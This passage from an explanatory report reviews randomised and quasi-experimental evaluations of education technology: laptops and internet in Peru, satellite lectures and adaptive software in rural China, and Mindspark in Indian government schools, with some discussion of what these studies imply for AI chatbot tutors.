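Perhaps 15 months was too short for teachers to work out how to use the laptops. The government gave laptops to the first trial's comparison schools once that study ended, so Cueto and colleagues followed a different set of 531 rural schools from the original lottery, 296 with the programme and 235 without. The 235 schools without the programme also gradually acquired laptops, reaching 0.4 per student by 2019, so in later years the study compared schools with many laptops to schools with fewer.

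Second-graders took national tests each year from 2009 to 2016. Scores did not rise from one group to the next relative to the comparison schools, though they should have if schools had been learning to use the laptops. With all years combined, the researchers could rule out average gains above 0.05 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in reading.

They also followed individual students through school. By eighth grade, students from the laptop schools scored about the same as the others. About 96 per cent of students in the comparison schools finished primary school, and the laptops made no difference to that rate. Only 6 per cent entered university on time, again with no significant difference between the groups.

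Some results suggested harm. The share of primary students who moved up a grade each year was 1 percentage point lower in the laptop schools. The 2024 version of the study also found that students in these schools were less likely to finish primary school on time. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026) summarized the published version in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*. They put the reduction in on-time completion at 2.1 percentage points and said the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

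Marcone had objected to the first trial's paper-and-pencil tests and asked what would have happened if researchers had tested "21st-century skills". In 2013, Cueto and colleagues tested digital skills in 140 of the schools. Students in the laptop schools scored 0.40 SD higher on using the XO, perhaps 0.17 SD higher on using an ordinary PC, and no higher on using the internet. Their gains were mostly in operating the XO, a laptop few employers would ever own.

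The same survey estimated a gain of 0.14 SD in general cognitive skills, slightly larger than the first trial's estimate. The gain was not statistically significant because the survey covered fewer schools, which widened the confidence interval to between just below zero and about 0.3 SD. The lack of significance is therefore weaker evidence against the first trial's result than it seems.

### Internet at home

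The rural schools had almost no internet, so a defender of OLPC could say that Peru never tried the full programme. Two trials in Lima, the capital, help to separate the effects of the laptop from those of the connection. In the first, reported in *One Laptop per Child at Home* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2015), about 1,000 primary school children received XO laptops without internet. The children became much better at using the XO, but their teachers reported that they put less effort into schoolwork.

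In *Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?*, Malamud, Cueto and colleagues (2018) offered free high-speed internet to 354 children who had won laptops. They ran eight training sessions and handed out a manual with links to Khan Academy, a free site of lessons and exercises. Five months later, these children scored about 0.3 SD higher on a test of internet skills than children without laptops. Their mathematics and reading had not improved, and the researchers could rule out an average gain above 0.08 SD.

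The laptops' records suggest why. Children visited entertainment and communication sites far more than educational ones, and the most popular sites were Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. The novelty also wore off. Before any of the children had internet, they used their new laptops on 40 per cent of days at first and on 16 per cent by December. Use jumped when the internet arrived, then fell again.

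Children who started with higher marks gained academically from the internet, while those with lower marks did not. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, but it is consistent with prior skill making the internet more useful. These children lived in cities, and at least 40 per cent of those not offered internet already had it at home. In Peru's poorer highland and Amazon regions, fewer than 10 per cent of households had internet at home.

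### Internet at school

Connecting schools to the internet produced a different result. In *Dynamic Impacts of School-based Internet Access on Student Learning*, Kho, Lakdawala and Nakasone (2021) used the test scores of more than 2 million second-graders at 23,318 public primary schools, urban and rural. They compared each school's results before and after it got internet, using schools that connected later or never to account for nationwide changes.

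In a school's first year with internet access, mathematics scores rose by 0.028 SD and reading scores by 0.018 SD. After five years, the gains were 0.111 SD and 0.063 SD. Each child took the test only once, so these gains compare second-graders at a school after it went online with earlier second-graders at the same school. Because the gains grew over time, the schools seem to have become better at using the internet.

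Internet access was not assigned at random. Schools needed electricity and a secure computer room to qualify, and larger schools had priority. Scores were not clearly rising before schools connected, which makes it less likely that improving schools got internet first. When the researchers allowed for any earlier trend, mathematics scores after connection still rose by an extra 0.013 SD per year.

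Kho and colleagues suggest that schools needed time to hire teachers with computer training. This explanation fits the early years better than the later ones, because the share of schools with such a teacher levelled off after about two years while test scores kept climbing. Most students also did not become regular internet users. In household surveys, the share who had used the internet in the past month rose from roughly 7 per cent to 16 per cent after six or more years.

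Teachers may have been the more important users. In a 2014 survey, 44 per cent of public primary teachers had no internet at home, and over 64 per cent of those at connected schools used the internet for online teaching courses. Marcone said that teachers most wanted lesson plans. If lesson plans and courses improved teaching, children could benefit without using computers themselves.

The study also allows a rough test of Toyama's claim about amplification. Schools with more qualified teachers per student seemed to gain more in the first three years, as Toyama would predict, but the other schools had caught up by about the fourth. Gains looked larger in schools with more students per teacher, which suggests that the internet partly made up for a shortage of teachers. Neither difference was statistically significant.

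By 2020, about 42 per cent of Peru's public primary schools had been online at some point, and these schools taught 81 per cent of students. The schools that had never been online were mostly small. In the laptop study, only 18 per cent of the rural comparison schools had internet in 2019. Kho and colleagues do not report separate effects for rural schools, and the national test excluded schools with fewer than five second-graders and those that taught in indigenous languages. Still, if the estimates are right, the rollout widened the gap between connected schools and the rest.

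### What was missing

The rural laptop schools in the first trial had electricity, machines and students who could operate them, but they lacked several other conversion factors, most obviously internet access. Some students also lacked permission to take the laptops home. Among parents whose children did not regularly do so, 42 per cent said the school forbade it and 27 per cent preferred to leave the laptop at school for fear of damage or theft. Thieves had taken only 0.3 per cent of the laptops. In the later study, about a fifth of students took their laptops home, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025).

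Teachers also lacked digital skills, and the training did little to improve them. In 2013, teachers at the laptop schools were 35 percentage points more likely to have had training on the XO than those at comparison schools, but they did no better on tests of digital skills. They reported using computers in class for 4.5 hours a week, compared with 3.7 at the other schools, a difference that could be due to chance.

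We can't tell from this evidence which shortage mattered most, because the laptop schools tended to have all of them at once. The Lima trial changed one condition, internet access at home, and scores did not change. The laptops also lacked software for teaching mathematics, a limitation that would have remained even in a school with excellent teachers and a fast connection.

### From laptops to chatbots

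Eugenio Severín, one of the first trial's researchers, told Bajak that it disproved "the magical thinking that mere technology is enough". That is a fair conclusion about handing out XO laptops, but it does not show that a chatbot would also fail. A child who got a sum wrong saw only the right answer on the XO's calculator, while a chatbot can explain the mistake, set a similar problem and check the next attempt. Kho and colleagues note that evaluations of software designed to teach typically find gains of 0.18 to 0.59 SD, so the choice of software matters a great deal.

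The Lima trial is a better guide to chatbots than the rural one because the children in Lima had easy access to explanations. They had been shown how to find Khan Academy, but they mostly used Facebook. Children given a free chatbot account to use at home would have the same distractions. The comparison is limited, though, because Khan Academy's lessons could not answer a child's own question and the trial ran for only five months before the main tests. The trial is even weaker evidence about a chatbot used in class, with a teacher choosing the task.

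The evidence from Peru is also a reason to be cautious about early results. The internet's first-year effect of 0.028 SD was far too small for a trial of 319 schools to detect. If a trial of that size found no effect after a year of using a chatbot, the chatbot might be ineffective, like the XO laptop, or its effect might grow over time, like that of the school internet programme. Waiting five years would help to tell these apart, although the chatbot would probably have changed several times by then.

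AI might also have worse results than the XO laptops, which could distract students from their homework but couldn't do it for them as a chatbot can.

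## Broadcast lessons and adaptive software in rural China

From 2004, China's government recorded lessons by some of the country's best teachers and gave rural schools the equipment to play them, whereas Peru sent its rural schools laptops without any software that followed the curriculum. Researchers later ran trials in rural Chinese primary schools of software that sets exercises, including a version that used AI to personalise them. The recorded lessons seem to have had large and lasting effects, while the AI version had no detectable benefit.

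### Lessons by satellite

In 2000, 14.3 per cent of teachers in China's rural secondary schools had a bachelor's degree, compared with about 32 per cent in urban ones, according to *The Effect of Computer-Assisted Learning on Students' Long-Term Development* (Bianchi, Lu and Song, 2020). Rural schools also spent about half as much per student. The government had tried paying teachers extra to move to poor areas, but most were reluctant to go, and many of those who went taught badly.

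The Modern Distance Education Program in Rural China sent recorded lessons to rural schools instead of sending teachers. The Ministry of Education picked experienced teachers, mostly from selective urban schools, and recorded them teaching every subject in the middle-school curriculum. The teachers spoke slowly and repeated difficult points because rural students were often behind. Between 2004 and 2007, the programme reached 2,445 of China's 2,861 counties. The smallest village schools got a television and a DVD player, other primary schools also got a satellite dish, and middle schools got all of this plus a computer room. The government reported that the programme reached more than 100 million students and cost 11.1 billion yuan, which is at most 111 yuan (about $17) per student.

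Schools played the lectures as part of ordinary lessons, and a local teacher stayed in the room to fix the equipment and keep students on task. Bianchi and colleagues used records of how many hours a week schools ran the equipment to estimate that the average middle-school student used it for at least five hours a week. This includes computer classes and other uses, so students may have spent less than that on the lectures.

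### Comparing counties and birth years

When choosing counties for the programme, the government favoured inland ones with many rural residents and poor communications, so a simple comparison with other counties would confuse the programme's effects with those of poverty. Bianchi and colleagues instead used the fact that the programme reached different counties in different years and came too late for anyone who had already finished middle school.

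They illustrate the method with two counties, Jinzhai, which the programme reached in 2004, and Taihu, which it reached in 2006. People born in 1990 were 14 when it came to Jinzhai, young enough to see the lectures in middle school. In Taihu, people born in the same year were already 16 when it arrived. Jinzhai's students might always have stayed in school longer, however, so the researchers subtract the difference between people born in 1988, who were too old for the programme in both counties:

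**effect = (Jinzhai 1990 − Taihu 1990) − (Jinzhai 1988 − Taihu 1988)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people born in 1990 averaged 9.9 years of schooling in Jinzhai and 8.8 in Taihu, a difference of 1.1 years. If the difference among those born in 1988 was 0.3 years, the programme's estimated effect is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8 years. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The full analysis combines many such comparisons, using data from the China Family Panel Studies, a national survey. It covers 4,996 people born between 1977 and 1994 who lived in the countryside at age 12. The survey did not record who had watched the lectures, so the result is an intention-to-treat effect for everyone of the right age in a county the programme had reached, whether or not they watched.

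The method works only if the counties would have followed similar trends without the programme. Before it began, schooling and test scores were not noticeably diverging between the counties that later received it and those that never did. Excluding the counties that never received it, which were richer, lowered the estimated effect on schooling only from 0.85 to 0.75 years. The researchers also controlled for other rural reforms of the period, such as new boarding schools and lower school fees.

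The effect appears abruptly at the expected age. Compared with people who were 27 when the programme arrived, those who were 15 completed 0.31 more years of schooling, and those who were 14 completed 1.20 more. Those who were 10 completed 1.61 more years, which is not significantly higher than the figure for the 14-year-olds, even though they could have the lectures throughout middle school and the 14-year-olds had them for only about a year. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that a single year was enough to learn better ways of studying, or that schools used the lectures most in the year before the high-school entrance exam, but they did not test either idea directly. Alternatively, something else may have changed for the same children at the same time, although it would have had to follow much the same county-by-county timetable.

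### Schooling, earnings and computer use

Overall, the programme raised schooling by 0.85 years, or about 9 per cent. In the survey's 2014 tests, people who had been young enough for the programme scored 0.18 SD higher in mathematics and 0.23 SD higher in Chinese. They were also about 8 percentage points more likely to use the internet, in a sample where 54 per cent were online, and they used computers more often for work.

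They also earned 59 per cent more, which is hard to explain by schooling alone. In China, an extra year of education usually raises earnings by about 20 per cent, so 0.85 years would account for only a third of the gain. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the programme prepared students for a labour market that was rapidly adopting computers. This explanation fits poorly with their argument in the same paper that computer skills contributed little to the results.

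The earnings figure also comes from very young workers. Everyone in the sample who had the programme was 14 or younger in 2004 and born no later than 1994, so they were between 20 and 24 in 2014. Some people of that age are still studying, and early wages are a poor guide to career earnings. The researchers' estimate that each student gained 42,995 yuan over a lifetime, nearly 400 times the programme's cost per student, therefore deserves more caution than the schooling result.

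People who had the programme also reported feeling more anxious and more nervous, by 0.17 and 0.24 SD, though each estimate was only weakly significant. The journal version, *The Effects of Computer-Assisted Learning on Students' Long-Term Development* (Bianchi, Lu and Song, 2022), lists a decrease in mental health among its main findings. The data can't show whether the lectures, longer schooling or more demanding jobs were responsible. A ministry that tracked only test scores and wages would have missed this decline.

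### How much of the gap it closed

To estimate the effect on the urban-rural gap, Bianchi and colleagues divided each gain by the gap that existed before the programme.

| Outcome | Gap before the programme | Estimated rural gain | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | 4.1 years | 0.85 years | 21% |
| Mathematics score | 0.84 SD | 0.18 SD | 22% |
| Chinese score | 0.62 SD | 0.23 SD | 37% |
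| Earnings | about 80% | 59% | 78% |

The working paper says rural people earn 80 per cent less than urban people, but that doesn't fit the last column. If urban people earned 100 and rural people 20, a 59 per cent rise would bring rural earnings to only about 32. The figures make sense if urban people earned 80 per cent more than rural people. Rural earnings of 100 would then rise to 159, closing most of the gap with urban earnings of 180.

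These percentages show how much the programme would have narrowed the gap if nothing had changed in the cities. They set the urban term in the gap formula to zero, which is reasonable for a programme that went only to rural schools. But urban schools may have been improving for other reasons, so the actual gap could have narrowed less than this or even widened.

### Which part of the programme worked

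Rural middle schools received recorded lectures, computers for students, and internet access that local teachers could use to prepare lessons. Bianchi and colleagues credit the lectures with most of the benefit, mainly because they found little evidence for other explanations. The programme's effect did not differ significantly between areas with more and less educated teachers, as one would expect it to if the equipment had worked by improving local teaching. Students who had the programme only in their last year of middle school gained almost as much as the others, even though schools often dropped computer science that year to prepare for the entrance exam, so computer classes are unlikely to explain the gains.

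The researchers reach this conclusion by elimination, and parts of their evidence are weak. The lectures were the same everywhere, so they take similar effects across counties as a sign that the lectures caused them. But a survey of 5,000 people spread over many counties can easily miss real differences between types of county. No group of middle schools received only the lectures or only the computers, which would have settled the question.

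The same results bear on whether technology substitutes for good teaching or complements it. A pure substitute should help most where teachers are weakest, while Toyama's amplification argument implies that technology should help most where they are strongest. Neither pattern appeared across counties, but within counties, students whose fathers had little education gained more schooling than others, as did women. The researchers suggest that educated parents had already been making up at home for poor teaching at school, so their children needed the lectures less. This explanation fits the substitute view, though the data do not show what parents did.

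### Software or extra study time?

Computer-assisted learning (CAL) usually means using software to practise a subject, often outside normal lessons. Several trials in China found that two 40-minute sessions a week raised mathematics scores by 0.12 to 0.18 SD. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, describes a gain of 0.17 SD in a trial where students worked in pairs, and says such programmes may be a cost-effective way to close gaps in student performance.

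But students who attend these sessions spend more time on mathematics than those who don't, so the gain might have come from the extra practice rather than the computer. To separate the two, Ma, Fairlie and colleagues (2024), in *Isolating the “Tech” from EdTech*, ran a trial with 4,024 students in grades 4 to 6 at 130 schools in poor counties of Shaanxi province. They randomly assigned 352 classes to three groups. One used mathematics software for 40 minutes every Sunday afternoon, another spent the same 40 minutes on pencil-and-paper workbooks, and the third had no extra session. The sessions ran from November 2017 to June 2018.

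The software and the workbooks covered the same part of the national textbook each week. The software gave students virtual coins for correct answers and marked wrong answers immediately. The workbooks had answers to the odd-numbered questions at the back. Adults supervised both kinds of session but were not allowed to explain mathematics.

With average scores for the three groups, the calculation is simple:

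**effect of the software itself = software group − workbook group**

**effect of extra study time = workbook group − group with no session**

This assumes that the sessions did not change how much homework students did. If students with the software had cut back on homework, for example, the comparison would have understated the software's benefit. The researchers found no significant change in homework time in either group.

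Students who used the software did not score significantly higher on the mathematics test than students who used workbooks or had no session. Boys who used the software gained 0.10 SD compared with boys who had no session, but not significantly more than boys who used workbooks. Girls showed no detectable gain. The software did make students like their mathematics class more than the workbooks did.

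The results for teachers' grades, which ranked students within each class, were slightly different. The software group's grades improved compared with the group that had no session, but not with the workbook group. The workbook group also did significantly better than the group with no session, so extra practice seems to have raised grades whether on a screen or on paper. An earlier version of the study, Ma, Fairlie and colleagues (2020), reported positive overall effects on "academic outcomes". In the published version, the effects for students as a whole appear in grades but not in test scores.

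Neither the software nor the extra study time raised average test scores in this trial, so it does not establish that extra time explains the gains in earlier trials. Earlier programmes also had twice as many sessions a week, and the researchers planned this trial to detect effects of about 0.14 SD, so it could have missed smaller ones. The trial does show that a good evaluation of educational software needs a comparison group that studies for the same amount of time.

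The trial included only boarders because day students could not attend sessions after school. Boarders made up 37 per cent of students at these schools, so most students could not have attended a supplementary programme on this model, even if their school had a computer for everyone.

### When the government ran the programme

How schools fit software into the week can matter as much as what the software does. *Institutions, Implementation, and Program Effectiveness* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of software that taught English to fourth-graders in Haidong, a poor part of Qinghai province. The trial covered 120 schools and 5,574 students during the 2013–14 school year. The local education bureau ran the programme at 40 schools, a university-based NGO ran the same programme at another 40, and the remaining 40 went without it.

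Students at the NGO's schools improved in English compared with both other groups. Students at the government's schools did no better than those without the software. Teachers at the government's schools received training of similar quality and held as many sessions, so the two versions would have looked equally successful in a report that counted only sessions.

Schools were instructed to hold the sessions during computer class, where students had been learning little. But 43 per cent of the government's schools held them during English lessons instead, compared with 14 per cent of the NGO's schools. In those schools the software replaced regular English teaching, and students ended up with less English instruction overall. English teachers ran the sessions in 35 per cent of the government's schools and 12 per cent of the NGO's. Officials called or visited less often than the NGO's staff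 and gave less help with technical problems.

Because the researchers randomly assigned who ran the programme at each school, the trial is good evidence that the implementer made the difference, but weaker evidence about why. Schools that replaced English lessons and schools that got less monitoring tended to do worse, but the researchers did not assign either of these at random. They suspect that officials had fewer resources or felt less outside pressure, but say they lack the data to check. The NGO was also close to the research, and a diagram of the trial labels its schools as the ones where the research team organised the programme. The NGO's result shows what careful implementation can achieve, while the government's result is probably closer to what a province would get by adopting the software everywhere.

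### The trial of AI personalisation

Neither trial tested whether software works better when it adapts to each student. Adaptive products usually include videos, games and extra practice too, so even a successful trial may provide little evidence about the adaptation itself. *Which Students Benefit from Personalized Learning* (de Barros and Ganimian, 2021) makes this point about earlier research on such products.

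*Putting AI to the Test* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI-personalised program with a non-personalised one among 8,647 students in 315 rural primary classes. The classes came from 105 schools, with one class per school in each of grades 4, 5 and 6. The researchers assigned classes to the AI version, the non-personalised version, or other educational activities without the software. According to the trial's registration, *Adaptive versus Non-adaptive EdTech* (Loyalka, 2023), they grouped classes with similar mathematics scores into sixes, then drew lots within each group. Each arm had about 105 classes and 2,800 students.

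The paper appeared in 2026, but the sessions ran for about ten weeks, from 4 April to 14 June 2021, and ended almost a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Loyalka's registration does not mention AI and uses the terms "adaptive" and "non-adaptive" for the two programs. These terms give a better idea of what the students used than "AI" does.

Adaptive programs generally keep a running estimate of each student's ability and use it to pick the next exercise. Products differ in how they do this, but one simple formula, the Rasch model, gives the idea. If *a* is a student's ability and *d* is an exercise's difficulty, measured on the same scale, then:

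**chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))**

A student has a 50 per cent chance of correctly answering an exercise at their level, and about a 73 per cent chance if the exercise is one unit easier. A program designed for students to succeed about three times out of four would choose the easier exercise. After a wrong answer, the program lowers its estimate of *a* and chooses an even easier exercise. Non-adaptive software gives every student the same exercises regardless of their earlier answers. None of this requires a conversation, so the trial does not test chatbot tutors, which can respond to a student's own question or explain an idea in a new way.

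The AI version did not significantly improve achievement. Ma and colleagues describe their estimates as precise enough to rule out "non-trivial positive effects". Under the planning assumptions of the workbook trial, a trial of this size, with 105 classes of about 27 students per arm, would have a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly ±0.09 SD. Drawing lots among classes with similar scores should have reduced that margin. The trial would very likely have detected a benefit as large as the 0.17 SD in the earlier trial of paired students.

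The researchers found no benefit from personalisation for students with low, middle or high starting scores, or on easier or harder test questions. For students in the middle third of starting scores, the AI version may have been less effective than the ordinary software. That result is tentative, because when researchers compare several groups, a difference will sometimes appear in one of them by chance.

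*When adaptive learning is effective learning* provides contrary evidence from two studies of Squirrel AI, one of China's first adaptive learning systems. Eighth-graders from two provinces who used it gained more in mathematics than students in classes led by expert teachers. But because the studies compared adaptive software with teachers rather than with ordinary software, the advantage could have come from more practice or quicker feedback, with personalisation adding little.

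### Why the lectures may have helped more

Some of the contrast may come from the research methods. The software trials assigned access by lottery, while the satellite study assumes that counties would otherwise have followed similar paths. If that assumption is somewhat wrong, the lectures' real effects could be smaller than estimated. Similarly, in Peru, a study of a non-random rollout of school internet found gains, while a randomised trial of laptops found none. Still, the satellite estimates held up under many checks, and only a large bias could explain away 0.85 years of schooling.

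The programmes also differed greatly in length. At five hours a week, a 40-week school year would include 200 hours with the satellite programme's equipment. The Sunday sessions in the workbook trial added up to about 20 hours, and the AI trial lasted only ten weeks. A longer trial of AI software might have shown a gain. The satellite data offer limited support for this, because students with several years of the programme did not gain significantly more than those with one, though even one year was far more than the software trials provided.

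Another plausible reason is that lectures and exercises solve different problems. A student who has never understood fractions needs an explanation, which the recorded teachers gave. Practice software helps most when a student has already been taught the idea in class. This fits the evidence that lectures were the part of the satellite programme that worked, but no trial has compared recorded lectures with the same number of hours of adaptive exercises in rural Chinese classes.

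Ma and colleagues suggest why personalisation might add little in China. Rural Chinese students are more likely to be working at grade level than students in poorer countries, their teachers are rarely absent, and classes move through a standard curriculum at a regular pace. If most of a class is ready for the same exercise, choosing a different one for each student achieves little. By contrast, adaptive software such as Mindspark in India has worked for students who were far behind and at very different levels. If personalisation mainly helps students who are behind, the lowest-scoring third in the AI trial should have benefited, but they did not. However, these students may still have been close enough to grade level for the ordinary exercises to suit them.

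The schools had also changed. When the satellite programme started, few rural teachers had a degree and very few rural households had a computer. By the time of the AI trial 17 years later, the schools were better, so on the substitute view technology had less to add. These studies differ in too many other ways to test that explanation. A test would require giving the same kind of programme to schools with very different levels of teaching.

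The satellite programme did not leave it to students or families to turn a resource into learning. The lectures took place during the school day, followed the curriculum and had an adult in the room, so students did not need a connection at home, a free afternoon or much self-discipline. But supervision and a matching curriculum cannot fully explain the programme's results, since the Sunday software sessions had both.

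Trials of current chatbots are under way in rural Chinese schools. *Learning with Machines* (Chen, 2026) describes one, registered in July 2026, with ninth-graders at eight rural middle schools. Students in the treatment group spend two hours a day on tablets with Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. Each session starts with a short test on the day's topic. The chatbot then identifies the student's mistakes and guides a long period of practice that adapts in difficulty. At that rate, students would reach the workbook trial's 20 hours in ten days. The researchers also plan to compare the results with those of urban students where possible, which would help show whether any gains narrow the gap.

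## Adaptive software in Indian government schools

In 2017, the average eighth-grader at 40 government schools in the northern Indian state of Rajasthan had roughly a fourth-grade level of mathematics. Individual students ranged from a second-grade to an eighth-grade level, and most of this variation was within classrooms. *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) reports the results of introducing Mindspark, an adaptive program that had already done well in a small trial in Delhi, at these schools. In rural China, where most students were near grade level, AI personalisation had no detectable benefit. The students in Rajasthan had more to gain from exercises at their own level, because most of a class like theirs will be unable to follow lessons based on the eighth-grade textbook.

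Students in many other Indian villages are also far behind the syllabus. ASER Centre's *ASER 2024 National findings* come from a household survey of 649,491 children in 17,997 villages. At government schools, 44.8 per cent of fifth-graders could read a text meant for second-graders. Among all eighth-graders, 45.8 per cent could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number.

### How Mindspark chooses exercises

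Educational Initiatives, an Indian assessment company, spent about ten years developing Mindspark. Students take a short diagnostic test when they first log in, and the program uses the results to find the grade level at which they can answer most questions. It then sets exercises from that level, whatever grade they are enrolled in, and adjusts the exercises as they answer. It sometimes returns students to an earlier topic after wrong answers.

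Many programs adapt only within a grade. If a sixth-grader struggles with fractions, such a program can slow down and offer more sixth-grade work on fractions. Mindspark can instead go back several grades and check whether the student understands whole numbers. This takes a large stock of exercises, and by 2021 Mindspark had over 45,000 questions.

### The Delhi trial

Muralidharan, Singh and Alejandro Ganimian first tested Mindspark at after-school centres in Delhi. They offered places by lottery to 314 of the students who had expressed interest. After 4.5 months, the intention-to-treat effects were gains of 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi. The mathematics gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

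These results were weak evidence of what a village school could expect. The students lived in a city and had signed up voluntarily. They used Mindspark in addition to their normal lessons, at centres whose staff had no other job, and the programme cost about $180 per student per year. A government school would have to fit the software into a full timetable, for every student, at a much lower cost.

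### Fitting the software into the school day

For the Rajasthan trial, Educational Initiatives identified 80 government schools in four districts with suitable space and facilities for a computer lab. The researchers paired schools of similar size within each district and drew lots to decide which school in each pair got Mindspark. About 6,500 students in grades 1 to 8 used it each year.

Muralidharan and Singh say the schools were in both rural and urban areas, but they give neither the rural share nor separate results for rural students. All 80 were Adarsh schools, which cover grades 1 to 12. Rajasthan wanted one in every village council area, so many of the 80 were probably rural. But they were not typical village schools. They averaged about 380 students and 15 teachers, whereas ASER Centre found in 2024 that just over half of government primary schools in the villages it sampled had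 fewer than 60 students.

Each school in the programme received laptops with extra batteries in case of power cuts. A local person, paid about $150 a month, looked after the machines and helped students log in but did not teach. Teachers were supposed to accompany their classes to the lab, answer questions and keep students working.

The school week had 48 periods of 35 to 40 minutes, and each grade spent six of them in the lab, three on mathematics and three on Hindi. In grades 6 to 8, three periods was almost half the time schools normally gave to each subject. Head teachers took some of the lab time from mathematics and Hindi lessons and the rest from other subjects, such as English and science.

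Most classrooms could not fit the 40 or 50 computers a full class would need, so some students had to share. Schools paired students of the same gender with similar diagnostic scores and gave weaker students priority for their own laptop. Each student in a pair had headphones and a separate login, but they shared a keyboard and mouse. Some students sat with a friend instead of their assigned partner.

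### What students gained

The researchers wrote their own tests, with questions from several grade levels, and gave them on paper so that familiarity with computers would not help.

| Measure | Mathematics | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Effect after 4 to 5 months | 0.15 SD | 0.11 SD |
| Effect after 18 months | 0.22 SD | 0.20 SD |
| Progress in comparison schools over 18 months | 0.47 SD | 0.31 SD |
| Average use per student in the second year | 32 hours | 27 hours |

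Students at the Mindspark schools learned about 50% more mathematics and about two-thirds more Hindi than students at the comparison schools. The early effects in Rajasthan were less than half as large as those in Delhi over a similar period, though in Rajasthan the software replaced lessons rather than adding to them.

Schools took some lab periods from other subjects, so students in grades 6 to 8 had about 25 per cent more total time for mathematics and Hindi than students in the comparison schools. The workbook trial in China showed that extra study time can look like an effect of software. Muralidharan and Singh looked separately at grades where total time had not increased and found similar gains, of 0.21 SD in mathematics and 0.18 SD in Hindi. Schools chose their own timetables, so this check is weaker than the main comparison, but it makes extra time an unlikely explanation for most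 of the gain.

The trial compared Mindspark with ordinary lessons, so it cannot isolate the effect of personalisation.

Muralidharan and Singh suggest that officials use hours on the program as a low-cost measure of whether it is working. In the second year, each additional 10 hours of mathematics on Mindspark was associated with a 0.07 SD higher score. At the average of 32 hours, this would be a gain of 0.22 SD, but the comparison with other schools shows an effect of only 0.14 SD that year. One likely reason is that every student in the Mindspark schools gave up lessons for the lab, so comparing heavy and light users doesn't count the learning lost from those lessons. More motivated students may also have used the program more. Hours are useful for spotting a school where the lab has stopped working, but estimates based on them probably exaggerate the program's benefit.

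### Staff and cost

In the third year, the programme saved money by having each lab assistant cover three or four schools. Use fell to about half its previous level. Educational Initiatives saw this in the programme's records and worked with the schools, and use had recovered by November. Over the whole year, use was about 15 per cent lower than in the second year. The estimated effect for the year also fell, from 0.14 to 0.10 SD in mathematics and from 0.12 to 0.07 SD in Hindi, although these differences could be due to chance.

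When observers visited labs that year, a teacher was present about half the time and the assistant less than a third of the time. Even so, about 75 per cent of students were working actively and 11 per cent were guessing or clicking at random. Students seem able to use this kind of software with little teaching, but the drop in use suggests that someone has to keep the lab running.

The programme cost about $41 per student in the first year, $37 in the second and $25 in the third. These figures assume that laptops last five years and that the software costs $2 per student per year, a fee Educational Initiatives waived for the trial. For comparison, Rajasthan spent about $565 per government school student in 2018–19. By 2024–25, Mindspark was in 2,217 government schools with about 266,000 students. Some recent programmes have one assistant for every eight schools, far fewer than the trial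 had.

### No improvement in school exams

Mindspark did not improve students' results in school exams, and most of the estimates for mathematics and Hindi were slightly negative. Muralidharan and Singh argue that this is because the exams test the grade-level syllabus, while over 97 per cent of the mathematics questions that eighth-graders saw on Mindspark came from lower grades. A student who progresses from fourth-grade to sixth-grade mathematics has learned a lot but may still get an eighth-grade question wrong.

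Some of the exams also left little room for improvement. Eighth-graders averaged 89 out of 100 on the half-year mathematics exam despite being about four grades behind, so high marks on it are poor evidence of grade-level knowledge. But the end-of-year exam was harder. Only 35 per cent of eighth-graders got a B or better in mathematics, and Mindspark students did no better on that exam either.

A capability theorist would consider this an incomplete success. Being able to read and calculate is valuable in itself, and the students improved at both. But if exam grades decide who can continue to further study, the way schools award those grades is a social conversion factor, and it kept the extra learning from giving students that opportunity. Starting in the first years of school, before students fall far behind, might avoid the conflict between teaching at a student's level and preparing for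 the exam. Muralidharan and Singh had planned to follow the students for longer, but schools closed for about 18 months during the pandemic.

### Which students gained most

In mathematics, the lowest-scoring fifth of students gained 0.19 SD over 18 months and the highest-scoring fifth gained 0.23 SD, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Hindi, the lowest fifth gained 0.28 SD and the highest 0.08 SD, which is some evidence that weaker students benefited more. Boys and girls gained about equally, as did richer and poorer students.

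Students' gains on easy and hard questions suggest that the program was adapting as intended. In mathematics, the weakest third improved by 6 percentage points on easy questions and 4 on hard ones, while the strongest third improved by about 2 points on easy questions and 9 on hard ones.

Muralidharan and Singh point out that equal gains are larger for weak students relative to their usual progress, because they learn less than their classmates in a normal year. But if everyone gains 0.2 SD, the gap between weak and strong students is the same as it would have been without the program.

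### Isolating personalisation

De Barros and Ganimian tested personalisation by itself. They gave Mindspark to 1,528 students in grades 6 to 8 at 15 government "model" schools in Rajasthan, randomly assigning students within each class to one of two versions. Half the students had the normal version, which could set exercises from any grade, and half had a version that offered only exercises from their enrolled grade. Students and teachers did not know who had which version.

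After nine months, students with the normal version scored 0.05 SD higher in mathematics on average than students with the restricted version, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.13 SD. Among students who had started in the bottom quarter of their grade, the difference was 0.22 SD. The other three-quarters must therefore have gained roughly nothing on average. *Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction* (Ganimian and de Barros, 2023), the published version, reports the same pattern.

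The result for the bottom quarter is less certain than a result for the whole sample because it rests on roughly 270 of the 1,078 students who took both the first and last tests. The share of students who missed the final test was similar in both groups, which makes serious bias less likely. Use of the program varied a lot from week to week. J-PAL's *The Impacts of Computer-Based Individualized Instruction on Math Learning in India* links this variation to possible problems with rooms, computers and coordination among teachers.

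The central government created model schools to improve rural education, so this experiment is more clearly about rural schooling than the larger trial is. But these schools admit students by entrance exam and teach in English. Their average sixth-grader was two grades behind in mathematics and their average eighth-grader two and a half, while eighth-graders at the Adarsh schools were about four grades behind on average. More students in an ordinary village school might be far enough behind to benefit, but no one has run the same experiment there.

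### From weak students to rural students

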